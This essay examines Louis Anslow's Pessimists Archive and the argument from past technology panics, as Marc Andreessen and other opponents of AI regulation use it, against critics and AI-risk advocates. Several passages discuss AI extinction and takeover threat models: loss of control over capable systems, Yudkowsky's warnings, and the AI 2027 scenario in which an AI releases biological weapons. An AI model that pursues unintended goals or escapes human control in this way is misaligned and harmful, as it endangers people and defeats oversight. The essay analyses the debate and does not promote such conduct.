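# Louis Anslow and Pessimists Archive in the debate over AI risk

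## What Pessimists Archive is and what it says about fear of AI

Pessimists Archive is an online collection of old newspaper clippings that express fears about inventions few people worry about now, such as the bicycle and the Walkman. Louis Anslow founded it and still curates it. The project began on Twitter, where it had an account by 2016, and has grown to include a website, a newsletter, a podcast and a merchandise store. Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation, most prominently the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, have cited it because it appears to show that people react to every new technology with the same fear and that the fear is usually wrong.

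On its About page, Pessimists Archive calls looking back at old fears "the best antidote to fear of the new". In its view, moral panic and "incumbent protectionism" spoil debate about emerging technology. Moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the danger, often spread by the press and campaigners. Incumbent protectionism is when an established trade attacks a new rival, or tries to stop it through the law, to keep its customers.

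Anslow made the podcast with Jason Feifer, the editor-in-chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine. According to a friendly profile, the Charles Koch Foundation's *Pessimists Archive* (2019), Feifer came across the Twitter feed in 2016, wrote to its founder and ended up hosting a show on the same theme. The show had covered 16 topics by March 2019. Its tone was light, and Feifer preferred fears so obscure that nobody remembers them. London coach drivers, for instance, resented the umbrella because rain brought them passengers. His favourite example is an 1896 interview with a hat-seller. Cyclists were buying caps instead of fancy felt hats, so the man proposed requiring every cyclist to buy two felt hats a year. This is a good example of incumbent protectionism, but an interview with one shopkeeper doesn't show how many people agreed with him.

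Anslow's author page at the technology magazine Freethink, *Louis Anslow*, describes him as a "writer and technologist", and his speaker page for the Ethereum conference Devcon, also titled *Louis Anslow*, describes him as a "writer, designer and curator". Most of his articles compare a current dispute with an earlier one. For Freethink, he has compared bans on lab-grown meat with a campaign against artificial ice, and worries about Twitter with worries about the telegram. He also notes that US rules once classed Macs as munitions, and asks whether today's AI rules will look as dated. A piece on his Big Think page, *Louis Anslow*, argues that Steven Spielberg and other artists need not worry about losing their jobs to AI, since it helped create films like *Jurassic Park*.

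In a July 2024 opinion piece listed on The Daily Beast's *Louis Anslow* page, Anslow describes experts and media outlets that had warned of electoral chaos from deepfakes adjusting to an anticlimax. The headline sensibly qualifies this with "yet". Here he checks a forecast about AI against what happened, which is better evidence about AI than historical examples such as the bicycle.

Judging by titles and subtitles, roughly a dozen of the more than a hundred posts in the Pessimists Archive newsletter concern AI, robots or automation. Several date from the first half of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. One discussed a warning about AI from 1863. Another, on the newsletter's list of popular posts, was titled "Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years". In June 2023 Anslow cast the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, as early AI doomers.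 "AI doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. They fear an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Another 2023 post, on typewriter licences, was later brought up in arguments about regulation.

The more recent posts follow the news closely. In March 2026, when New York City was moving to ban legal advice from AI, Pessimists Archive published a post about how New York had once banned free legal advice over the radio. In June, Anslow compared Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, to SATAN, a 1990s program that looked for weaknesses in software. In October, he wrote about 1976, when mathematicians argued fiercely over a computer's part in a proof.

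Pessimists Archive is openly an advocacy project. It says the organisations that support it do so "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". The Abundance Institute, a US group that promotes emerging technologies and wants to move public opinion about them from pessimism to optimism, has listed both Anslow and Feifer as fellows. These ties are a reason to ask which clippings Anslow looks for, though they don't make any of the clippings false.

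### The argument from past panics

The inference that people draw from the clippings, the argument from past panics, has four steps:

1. Many earlier technologies, the telephone and the bicycle among them, met with public alarm when they were new.
2. The alarm proved exaggerated, and people now use these things without a thought.
3. People today voice similar alarm about AI.
4. So the alarm about AI is probably exaggerated too.

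A cautious reader can stop before the fourth step and use the history only as a reason to ask, when somebody says that AI is different, how it is also the same. A good deal of Anslow's writing fits this weaker form of the argument. In one article for Freethink, he asks whether the disruption from AI art is new or only feels new. In another, he goes back to 1912, when fake photographs of the US president led to calls for regulation, and looks for mistakes to avoid in regulating AI images. A reader could agree with both articles and still think AI is very dangerous.

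SATAN and Mythos both look for holes in software, and both are as useful to attackers as to defenders, so the dilemma is not new. But SATAN checked for weaknesses its programmers already knew about, while a model like Mythos can search for holes nobody has recorded. The clippings don't show how much that difference matters, so they can't establish whether the experience of the 1990s is reassuring.

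Feifer has gone further than the weak form, but he claims only that today's warnings are probably wrong. In a *Washington Post* article that names Anslow as his collaborator, Feifer (2018) allowed that critics of phones and social media might be right, though he called the past record of such warnings "not strong". A year later he told the Charles Koch Foundation that if people were wrong in the past, "today's people are likely wrong, too."

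The strong form of the argument is that fear of AI is unfounded because the earlier fears were. The podcast's first episode came close to saying this. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) reproduces a manifesto from that episode, which described fears of the phone, the bicycle and the novel as "foolish" and included the question "Why can't we trust our own history?" The computer scientist Andrew Ng seems to assume the same conclusion in an endorsement that Pessimists Archive displays on its newsletter's About page. Ng wondered whether statements about human extinction from AI would one day be added to the clippings, after the present alarm "dies down".

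The weak form gives little help to accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose deliberate slowing, because raising a question is not a reason to reject a regulation. They need at least the claim about odds, which requires a fair sample, and the podcast was never designed to provide one.

Feifer told the Charles Koch Foundation that his ground rule was to cover only things that are "totally settled", so settled that nobody remembers anyone objecting. He had to be talked into an episode on vaccination because people still fight about it, and he conceded that some fears about television are still being tested. The rule suits a comic history show, but it makes the show useless for estimating how often fears come true. If a technology is included only once everybody has accepted it, nearly all the fears in the collection will look mistaken, even if half of all such fears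 come true. The rule governed the podcast and not necessarily every clipping on the website, but a site devoted to technophobia and moral panic selects its material in a similar way.

A remark that Pessimists Archive posted on Bluesky in November 2025 contains the same error. Henry Colburn observed, 193 years earlier, that "objects of the highest importance to mankind" are at first "slighted and condemned", and that later generations smile at the mistake. He may be right, but he starts with the objects that turned out to be important. It doesn't follow that whatever people condemn will turn out to be important, or even harmless.

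Step 2 is also open to some doubt, even for the cases in the collection. In a 2022 newsletter, Pessimists Archive cited a 1906 editorial on chauffeur's wrist, typewriter back and telephone ear as an example of the "hypochondria" that new technology brings on. But chauffeur's wrist was probably a real injury. Early drivers started their engines with a hand crank that sometimes kicked back, and doctors still call one kind of broken wrist a chauffeur's fracture. A fear can look silly in hindsight because somebody fixed the problem, as engineers did here by inventing the electric starter.

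The *Quillette* essay, published in June 2019, was an early attack on the whole approach. It criticises techno-optimists, who hold that new technology does far more good than harm and should face few restrictions. Some of its arguments are poor. It cites the failure of 90 per cent of startups and 95 per cent of new consumer products as evidence that new things are bad, but a product can fail commercially without harming anyone. It also argues that the past is no guide to unprecedented events. Before the 2008 mortgage crisis, for example, forecasting models did not predict a collapse in house prices because their data contained none. This is a fair warning about extrapolation, but the essay goes so far as to call historical analogies "analogies to nothing at all", which would also rule out its own examples.

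Leaded petrol made cars run better and caused widespread brain damage. Freon cooled refrigerators and damaged the ozone layer until an international agreement banned it. People adopted both happily, so popularity did not show that either was safe. A collection of needless alarms will never include such cases, because people weren't worried enough about them.

According to the Quillette essay, the Luddites, skilled artisans who feared that machines would replace their craft with factory drudgery, were right, and so were the moralists who predicted that the motor car would make casual sex easier. Most people today don't mind. "The alarm proved exaggerated" can therefore mean that the predicted thing never happened, or that it did happen and later generations got used to it. The second kind of case offers no comfort about existential risk, because people would have to survive to get used to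 the outcome.

### The fallacies, the cynics and the one fear

Anslow collects clippings, but he also has theories about why people keep reacting to new technology as they do, and he likes to name them. His Devcon talk was about a "Franklin Fallacy". *Luddite Populism*, Tracinski's interview from 2022, introduces a "Black Mirror fallacy", named after the television series about technology going wrong, and a scarcity bias that makes people nostalgic for a past that was never so good. The 2022 Pessimists Archive newsletter adds age as an explanation. It cites a study in which people were more cynical about technologies invented after their birth, and Douglas Adams's joke that anything invented after you turn thirty-five is against the natural order of things.

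This psychological account may well be true. It would explain why people become alarmed whether or not there is danger, and so why their alarm alone is weak evidence of danger and no evidence of safety.

Two interviews with the Rational Optimist Society, which runs a newsletter and podcast under headings such as "Optimists Make Money", apply these ideas to AI. The longer one, which runs 72 minutes, is about "seven deadly cynics", groups that Stephen McBride, a co-founder of the society, describes in his second *New Podcast* announcement as "working to kill the future". He also promises a "pyramid of progress" and an explanation of why fear-mongers never face consequences for being wrong. Audible's blurb for *Why the AI Panic is a Lie (And It's a Good Thing)* lists politicians and protectionists among the seven, and summarizes Anslow's thesis as the claim that the current hysteria is about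 power, not safety.

This argument concerns the motives of the people who raise the alarm, which makes it different from the one about past panics, though the archive's coach drivers and hat-seller lead naturally to it. But people with an interest in the outcome can still be right. A coach driver who says that an umbrella will ruin him may be both greedy and correct. The charge of protectionism also fits some critics of AI much better than others. It is a natural suspicion when lawyers object to legal advice from a chatbot. It is harder to apply to Geoffrey Hinton, whom Anslow's post on Wiener mentions among those warning about AI, because Hinton spent his career helping to invent the technology. If critics' motives count, the motives of people with a financial stake in AI should count too.

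The same Audible blurb mentions Anslow's view that the panic over the *War of the Worlds* radio broadcast was a media hoax. If newspapers can invent a panic over a radio play, the archive's clippings of alarmed headlines, such as those about the Walkman, may also overstate how alarmed people were.

McBride's *New Podcast* announcement gives the shorter interview the title "The only AI fear to take seriously" but doesn't name that fear. It also lists a "Frankenstein fallacy" and a framework of "Three P's" that is supposed to predict every technology panic in history, without explaining either. The Frankenstein label, like the *Black Mirror* one, suggests a complaint that people base their expectations of technology on horror stories. Another listed topic is how to predict real technological risks more accurately.

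That last item and the title itself are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the argument. If one fear about AI deserves serious attention, then the record of past panics is not enough to dismiss fears about AI in general. Anslow must be relying on facts about AI to distinguish that fear from the rest, since a clipping about coffee or chess would count equally against them all.

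## How Marc Andreessen and other technology optimists use the archive

Pessimists Archive owes much of its place in the AI debate to Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen made his name with an early web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He told a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

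Andreessen has a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day his essay appeared that AI is core to many of the startups he invests in, and he ends the essay by promising that his firm will back as many AI engineers as it can. If his case against new restrictions prevailed, those investments would probably be worth more.

### What Andreessen takes from the archive

Andreessen cites the archive under the heading "So Why The Panic?", where he claims that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He describes a moral panic as a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. He credits "the fine folks at Pessimists Archive" with documenting these panics, and links to the archive's post on Norbert Wiener to show that today's panic about AI is not the first one about AI.

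The clippings show only that somebody objected to each of these inventions, often in print and sometimes absurdly. They don't show that every important technology met with alarm, or that the objectors expected the end of society. The hat-seller of 1896, for example, expected to lose sales. Wiener did fear what thinking machines might do, but one mathematician's fear doesn't amount to a widespread panic.

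Andreessen acknowledges that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a moral panic doesn't mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". This is the weak form of the argument from past panics, and it is correct. But he then largely withdraws the concession by saying that a moral panic is "by its very nature irrational" because it inflates what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria. He has no doubt that the alarm about AI is a full-blown moral panic.

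But if a moral panic is irrational by definition, nobody can identify one without first knowing how big the danger is. People terrified of a real approaching asteroid would not be in a moral panic. So Andreessen needs an independent reason to think the danger from AI is small, and old clippings about radio can't provide one.

Andreessen's main argument about extinction is that fearing it from AI is a "category error". He says animals fight to survive because evolution primed them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, and it has no goals, so it can't have the goal of killing anyone.

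This would be a good argument if the danger depended on AI being alive. A chess program isn't alive and doesn't want anything in the way a person does, but it can still beat a person at chess. The people Andreessen is answering worry about a very capable system steering towards an outcome its makers didn't intend, whether or not that counts as wanting. He also can't use the claim that people will keep control as a premise, because the two sides disagree about whether they will.

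The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, cites chatbots that invented court rulings, though nobody designed them to, as an everyday example of the control problem. He also notices that Andreessen describes AI as "infinitely compassionate" near the start of the essay and as mere code later. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he doesn't think Andreessen has given readers a reason to share that view.

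Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. He asks what would falsify it, and how anyone would know a danger zone was near. The second is a good question for anyone who wants to regulate AI. But his own forecast, that people will stay in control of much more powerful systems, is no easier to test in advance.

The rest of Andreessen's case against extinction risk is about motives. He divides supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from it, such as chief executives who want the government to shut out smaller competitors. He says researchers who study AI risk for a living are "paid to be doomers" and describes the movement around them as an apocalypse cult.

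The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has since replied to the general charge of self-interest. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. The survey doesn't prove the researchers right, but it does make it hard to believe that the worry comes mainly from people with something to sell.

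Andreessen accepts two fears about AI outright. He agrees that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he recommends using existing laws and AI-based defences against them. He also thinks China may win the race for AI, which he calls the greatest risk of all. Americans have overestimated a rival's technology before. Around 1960, many of them believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead. Andreessen doesn't infer that the fear of Chinese AI is probably exaggerated too, and he is right not to, because that depends on what China is actually doing. By the same reasoning, past mistaken fears don't show that the fears he dismisses are exaggerated.

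### The manifesto, the other endorsements and the accelerationists

In October 2023 Andreessen published a sequel, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Fortune (2023) called a defence of "infinite growth and libertarian capitalism". In it he says he believes in accelerationism and, in place of citations, lists "patron saints" to read. The Pessimists Archive Twitter account is near the top, right after those of two pseudonymous users who helped found the "effective accelerationism" movement. This is the clearest documented case of an accelerationist promoting the archive, though he only includes it in a reading list. The manifesto's opening lines, quoted by VentureBeat, return to the theme of false alarms by claiming that "we are being lied to" by people who say that technology takes jobs and increases inequality. Andreessen's firm reposted a discussion of the manifesto between Horowitz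 and Andreessen (2023) on 1 January 2026.

Some readers found the archive through Andreessen, including a guest essayist in the South African Daily Maverick. The essayist enjoys the old articles, "mostly written by outraged journalists", and predicts that the "froth of moral panic about AI" will lead to questionable policy.

Besides Andreessen's praise, Pessimists Archive displays endorsements from Andrew Ng and from Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist. In a November 2023 tweet, Ng looks forward to the end of the alarm over extinction and praises the site for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations", such as elevators and radio.

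In May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, Pinker tweeted that the archive was "invaluable in putting today's tech moral panics in historical perspective". He didn't mention AI, though he had already argued against fears of AI catastrophe in a 2018 book. In 2026 he became one of the best-known critics of AI doomers. He calls most of their scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), though its subtitle accepts that the dangers of AI are real. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) criticises "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one version of the forecast, an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone.

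Pinker's case against such scenarios starts from the view that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be increased until it becomes omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each GPT model has plainly been more intelligent than the last, that Pinker doubted in 2022 and again in 2023 that this would continue, and that an OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

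Alexander is right about the progress, but it doesn't follow that a more intelligent system would seek power. Pinker also questions whether it would, according to the episode page for *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict on the exchange, Robbins (2026) decides that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned, and that they differ only over "the nature of the machine". Pinker found the archive useful in 2019, but reading about the panic over bicycles can't settle this disagreement, because it is about AI.

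### What universal alarm can prove

Jacobs asked in the margin beside Andreessen's citation of the archive whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people are in Pessimists Archive.

Some early warnings about harmful products proved right. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999, a delay that the European Environment Agency examined in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001). Leaded petrol was popular with motorists, but it also had critics, as David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz describe in *A "Gift of God"?* (1985). In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public recognized the danger.

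Nobody finds these warnings funny now, so a collection of fears that look foolish leaves them out.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 new technologies appear and all of them cause alarm, as Andreessen says every important technology does. Suppose also that 20 prove dangerous and 80 prove harmless. Somebody who collects clippings only about the harmless ones will end up with 80 false alarms and no true ones, and visitors to the collection may conclude that alarm is always mistaken. In fact, a technology that causes alarm has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous:

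P(dangerous, given alarm) = P(alarm, given dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(alarm) = 1 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.2

That was also the chance before anybody knew about the alarm. When everything causes alarm, alarm carries no information.

If people fear every new technology, widespread fear of AI doesn't show that AI is dangerous. But the same calculation doesn't help Andreessen, because the chance of danger hasn't gone down either. His argument also depends on the word "every". If only 40 of the 80 harmless technologies had caused alarm, along with all 20 dangerous ones, the chance of danger for an alarming technology would be 20 in 60, or about 33 per cent. Fear would then be some evidence of danger.

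Now suppose that 20 of the 100 technologies share a worrying feature, such as that their makers can't reliably predict what they will do, and that 15 of these are among the dangerous ones. A technology with that feature has a 75 per cent chance of being dangerous. This example shows why the archive doesn't weaken arguments based on the particular features of AI. Its numbers are invented too, so they aren't evidence that AI has such a feature or that the feature is so dangerous.

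A forecast about AI based on past cases depends heavily on which cases someone chooses as the reference class. Andreessen uses new technologies in one part of his essay and apocalypse cults in another. The political scientist John Mueller prefers failed predictions of war and ruin. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), he recalls that in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war.

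These cases are closer to AI doom than the bicycle is, because they also involved predictions of catastrophe. One of them is awkward for Mueller, though. After the First World War, the British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Civilisation survived, but the next war killed tens of millions of Europeans, so anyone who had dismissed the warning as alarmism would have been badly wrong about what mattered most.

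The historian Rutger Bregman (2026) compares forecasters instead. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, he contrasts critics who kept saying that AI was a con or had stopped improving with a small group whose claims sounded insane but who, he says, have been right for ten years. He used to think that young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. His reference class at least consists of predictions about AI. But predicting how capable AI will become is different from predicting what it will do to people, and nobody yet has a track record of predicting extinction.

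### Jobs as a test case

Fear of losing work to machines is a fairer test of the argument from past panics, because economists have employment figures for the whole period and don't have to rely on warnings that a collector chose for being amusing.

Anslow's article was out by 25 March 2023, when The Dangerous Economist published *Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years*, a blog post that borrows his title and quotes him. In the original article, Pessimists Archive goes through fears of machines taking jobs decade by decade. In 1922 the president of the Rockefeller Foundation asked whether education could "run fast enough" to beat the machines. In the 1930s Einstein blamed machines for the Depression. In the 1940s a US senator wanted to tax employers who used more automation than average, an idea that Bill Gates revived in the 2010s. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that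 such fears had plagued people for 150 years and had always proved groundless.

The article quotes Keynes's remark that "We are being afflicted with a new disease", technological unemployment, as an example of the mood. But in the same essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes called this a temporary phase of maladjustment and expected living standards to rise enormously. His view was much closer to Anslow's than the quotation suggests.

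The article's conclusion is more cautious than its title. It says the debate is about how fast technology will take jobs and how many it will create, and that lost jobs are easier to picture than jobs nobody has invented yet.

Andreessen tells the same history but draws the far stronger conclusion that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will." He points to the panics over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, after which the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. He argues that machines make production cheaper, so prices fall. People spend the savings on other things, and new industries grow to supply them and hire the displaced workers. Those workers produce more than before, so employers compete to pay them more. He says people who expect mass unemployment are assuming that there is a fixed amount of work.

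This mechanism explains much of the past two centuries, but extra spending creates jobs for people only if they can still do some of the work better or more cheaply than machines. So far, every machine has left plenty of such work. Andreessen does consider an AI that could replace all human labour. He answers that entrepreneurs would found new industries and employ "as many people and AI as they could", and that the cycle would repeat if AI took over that work too. He doesn't explain why they would hire people again. A commenter on the Pessimists Archive article made the same point by writing "We're the horse now", a comparison to the horses that cars replaced.

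In *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism*, the journalist Robert Wright (2024) objects to the history itself. He points out that the outsourcing panic was a fear that jobs would move from the United States to countries such as China. The worldwide number of jobs can't show whether that fear was mistaken, because it stays the same when a job moves from Ohio to Guangdong. Wright says that outsourcing hurt many American workers, especially in manufacturing, and that automation did too. He accepts that technology tends to make people richer in the long run, but worries that this may take a very long time and that the anger in the meantime could do serious political damage. He acknowledges that Andreessen has a more specific argument about AI, but postpones discussing it.

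David George, a general partner at Andreessen's firm, a16z, made a better optimist reply than Andreessen's in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, published in May 2026. George accepts that AI will "absolutely eliminate some tasks and compress some roles", and that this may already be happening. He denies that it will cause permanent unemployment across the whole economy. He expects rising productivity to increase the demand for labour by making labour more valuable. This position is much easier to defend than "never will". George also concedes most of what Wright asked for, since knowing that the damage isn't economy-wide does little to help a laid-off clerk. He has the same financial interest as Andreessen.

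George and Wright could both be right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country loses 1 million office jobs over three years while the rest of its economy adds 3 million. Total employment rises by 2 million, which is consistent with George's view. But the increase doesn't help a graduate who wanted an office job, and this is the kind of loss that Wright says a total can hide.

Nobody could tell from the job counts alone whether AI was to blame for the lost office jobs. In March 2026 Andreessen said that companies were heavily overstaffed and that AI was the "silver bullet excuse" for cutting jobs (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). His claim is about payrolls today and doesn't depend on any history of panics. If he is right, the layoffs that companies blame on AI are not evidence that AI destroys work.

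## The archive against the 2023 pause letter and the people it calls AI doomers

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't stop quickly. The letter was the first pause proposal (a call to stop or delay the development of the most powerful AI systems, by agreement or by law) to attract wide attention. Elon Musk, who had helped to fund the institute, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak both signed it. No major lab paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

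A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has warned about AI for some twenty years, wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too short. He thought building a superhumanly intelligent AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to track all sales of GPUs, the chips AI training depends on, and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

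Critics have often misreported Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes, which described how states should enforce an international agreement against a country that defied it. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt shortened it to a demand that "data centers should be bombed". The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) wrongly reports that he called for "theoretical nuclear strikes on server farms". Shapira was still complaining in 2026, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, that people mischaracterise the line. But Yudkowsky also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of one.

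### The comparison with Paul Ehrlich

Pessimists Archive responded on 31 March with a guest post, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023). It compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. The world's population has since grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, but food production grew faster, and famine on that scale never came. McKenzie expects Yudkowsky to be just as wrong. He also thinks both men did harm by being persuasive, because governments that believed in overpopulation later sterilised people by force in India and limited families to one child in China.

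The Indian half of this history is mostly accurate. India's family planning programme began in 1952, well before Ehrlich's book, but its worst abuses came in 1975–77. Ehrlich had argued that the United States should help India sterilise fathers of three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause".

McKenzie's claim that China's government adopted Ehrlich's ideas is much weaker. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh gives the central scientific role in the origins of the one-child policy to Song Jian, a missile engineer. Song learned about population modelling from European researchers in 1978, when work inspired by the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* was in fashion. China had also been pressing couples to have fewer children since the early 1970s. Western alarm about population did reach Beijing, but McKenzie credits Ehrlich alone with the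 influence of a much wider body of thought. The Daily Beast repeats the claim and also names Ehrlich.

McKenzie calls both men fatalists who leave people nothing to do but wait for death, which is odd because he also objects to the drastic things they wanted people to do. Ehrlich's forecast failed because new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests. Norman Borlaug, who bred the wheat, was himself worried about population, and in his 1970 Nobel lecture he described the extra food as a breathing space. Someone could likewise find a reliable way to control very capable AI systems, but the Ehrlich story gives no reason to expect this, because his forecast failed for reasons specific to crops.

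McKenzie's best argument is his reply to Yudkowsky, who had compared people fighting a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. McKenzie says that chess is a small, closed game with equal sides, which a computer can play against itself millions of times, and that nobody can practice running a country that way. He adds that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns.

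He is right that Stockfish's training doesn't carry over to the world at large. Yudkowsky's comparison makes the narrower point that you can know who will win without knowing how. A commenter on Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* used the example of the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, saying anyone can predict that you'll lose to him, but not by which moves. Whether that applies outside chess depends on how much of the real contest is decided by skill rather than luck, and on how much of it an AI can practise. It can practise a good deal of programming and hacking, because a computer can check the results.

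McKenzie also says that a pause would kill people, since AI would otherwise help to discover drugs that save them. The letter asked for a halt only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have left most of the specialised programs that biologists use alone. Still, delay does have a cost, and some invented numbers help to show how much the argument can bear. Suppose AI will eventually produce drugs that save a million lives a year, and a six-month pause delays every one of them by six months. The pause costs 500,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, it saves more than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

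500,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000625, or about 1 in 16,000.

The pause is not worthwhile if the danger is practically zero, as McKenzie believes, but it is well worthwhile to somebody who thinks six months of safety work would remove even a small part of a 10 per cent risk. The signatories didn't show that six months would achieve this, and this kind of calculation can justify almost any precaution if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. But McKenzie can't use the lost lives to show that the danger is small, because whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how large the danger is.

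McKenzie ends by asking by what date Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong if doom hasn't happened, and predicts that he never will. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who forecasts disaster, and Pessimists Archive has since found a good example of why. According to its *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), the security expert Donn Parker expected the 1995 release of SATAN, a program that looked for weaknesses in computer networks, to leave the internet "completely wrecked". A month later he conceded this hadn't happened yet, but suggested it was only a matter of time.

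However, Yudkowsky predicts what will happen if somebody builds a superhumanly intelligent AI, so a quiet decade without one wouldn't test his prediction. It would be fair to ask him for something to look for in the meantime, such as whether models become harder to control as they become more capable. McKenzie also made a forecast when he denied that a superhuman AI was anywhere close to being built, and he gave no date by which he would abandon it.

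### Tristan Harris, the survey and the cost of caution

The Daily Beast targets people who made their names criticising social media, chiefly Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Harris signed the pause letter, as did the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. The Daily Beast says they moved on to AI because social media no longer got them attention. It also embeds a 2021 Pessimists Archive tweet that advises people to ask both how a new technology is different this time and how it is the same.

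That advice works well against one claim Harris made in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, that nobody had ever talked about the bicycle the way people talk about social media. The archive has newspaper clippings showing that people did, and old newspapers are the right evidence against a false claim about the past.

The charge of opportunism is harder to settle. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris says he turned to AI after people inside the major labs called him in January 2023 about an arms race. Only he and the callers can confirm this. Not all the signatories were doomers. Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the letter, notes that many did not believe in an existential risk and signed to draw attention to other problems.

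The Daily Beast makes a stronger case against a statistic Harris was using. He was telling audiences that half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction. When the journalist Kara Swisher pointed out that this came from one question with about 150 responses, he told her not to trust one survey. Weeks later he, Harari and Aza Raskin built a *New York Times* article around the statistic. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10 per cent chance that it would crash. The Daily Beast adds that only 3 per cent of the 4,271 researchers contacted had answered the question. Weiss-Blatt (2023) had criticised the same "dubious survey stats" that April.

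The 3 per cent figure is less damning than it looks because many of those who didn't answer the question never saw it. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, showed different questions to different random groups of respondents. The sample was still small, so Harris relied on thin evidence, but later surveys have supported his number. AI Impacts ran a much larger survey later in 2023, with 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, more than half did.

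The comparison with an aeroplane is weak because engineers can say how likely a plane is to crash from tests of its parts and studies of thousands of earlier flights. AI researchers were guessing about machines that didn't exist, and knowing how to build today's models doesn't make anyone good at forecasting what later ones will do. Most people invited to the larger survey didn't reply, and about two-thirds of those who did thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The surveys are good evidence that worry is common among people who know the technology, but much weaker evidence that 10 per cent is the right estimate.

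The Daily Beast argues more broadly that excessive caution has done terrible harm. Its best example is nuclear power. When fear of reactors leaves a country burning coal, the smoke kills people. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels.

The Daily Beast goes too far when it says that millions of children in poor countries have lost their sight or their lives because of the campaign against genetically modified crops. This seems to refer to golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind and kill children. Opposition and slow regulation did hold golden rice back, but so did technical problems. The first version, announced in 2000, contained too little of the vitamin A source to do much good. In 2014 the economists Justus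 Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay had led to the loss of 1.4 million life years in India over a decade. That is a dreadful loss, but one child's death can account for dozens of life years.

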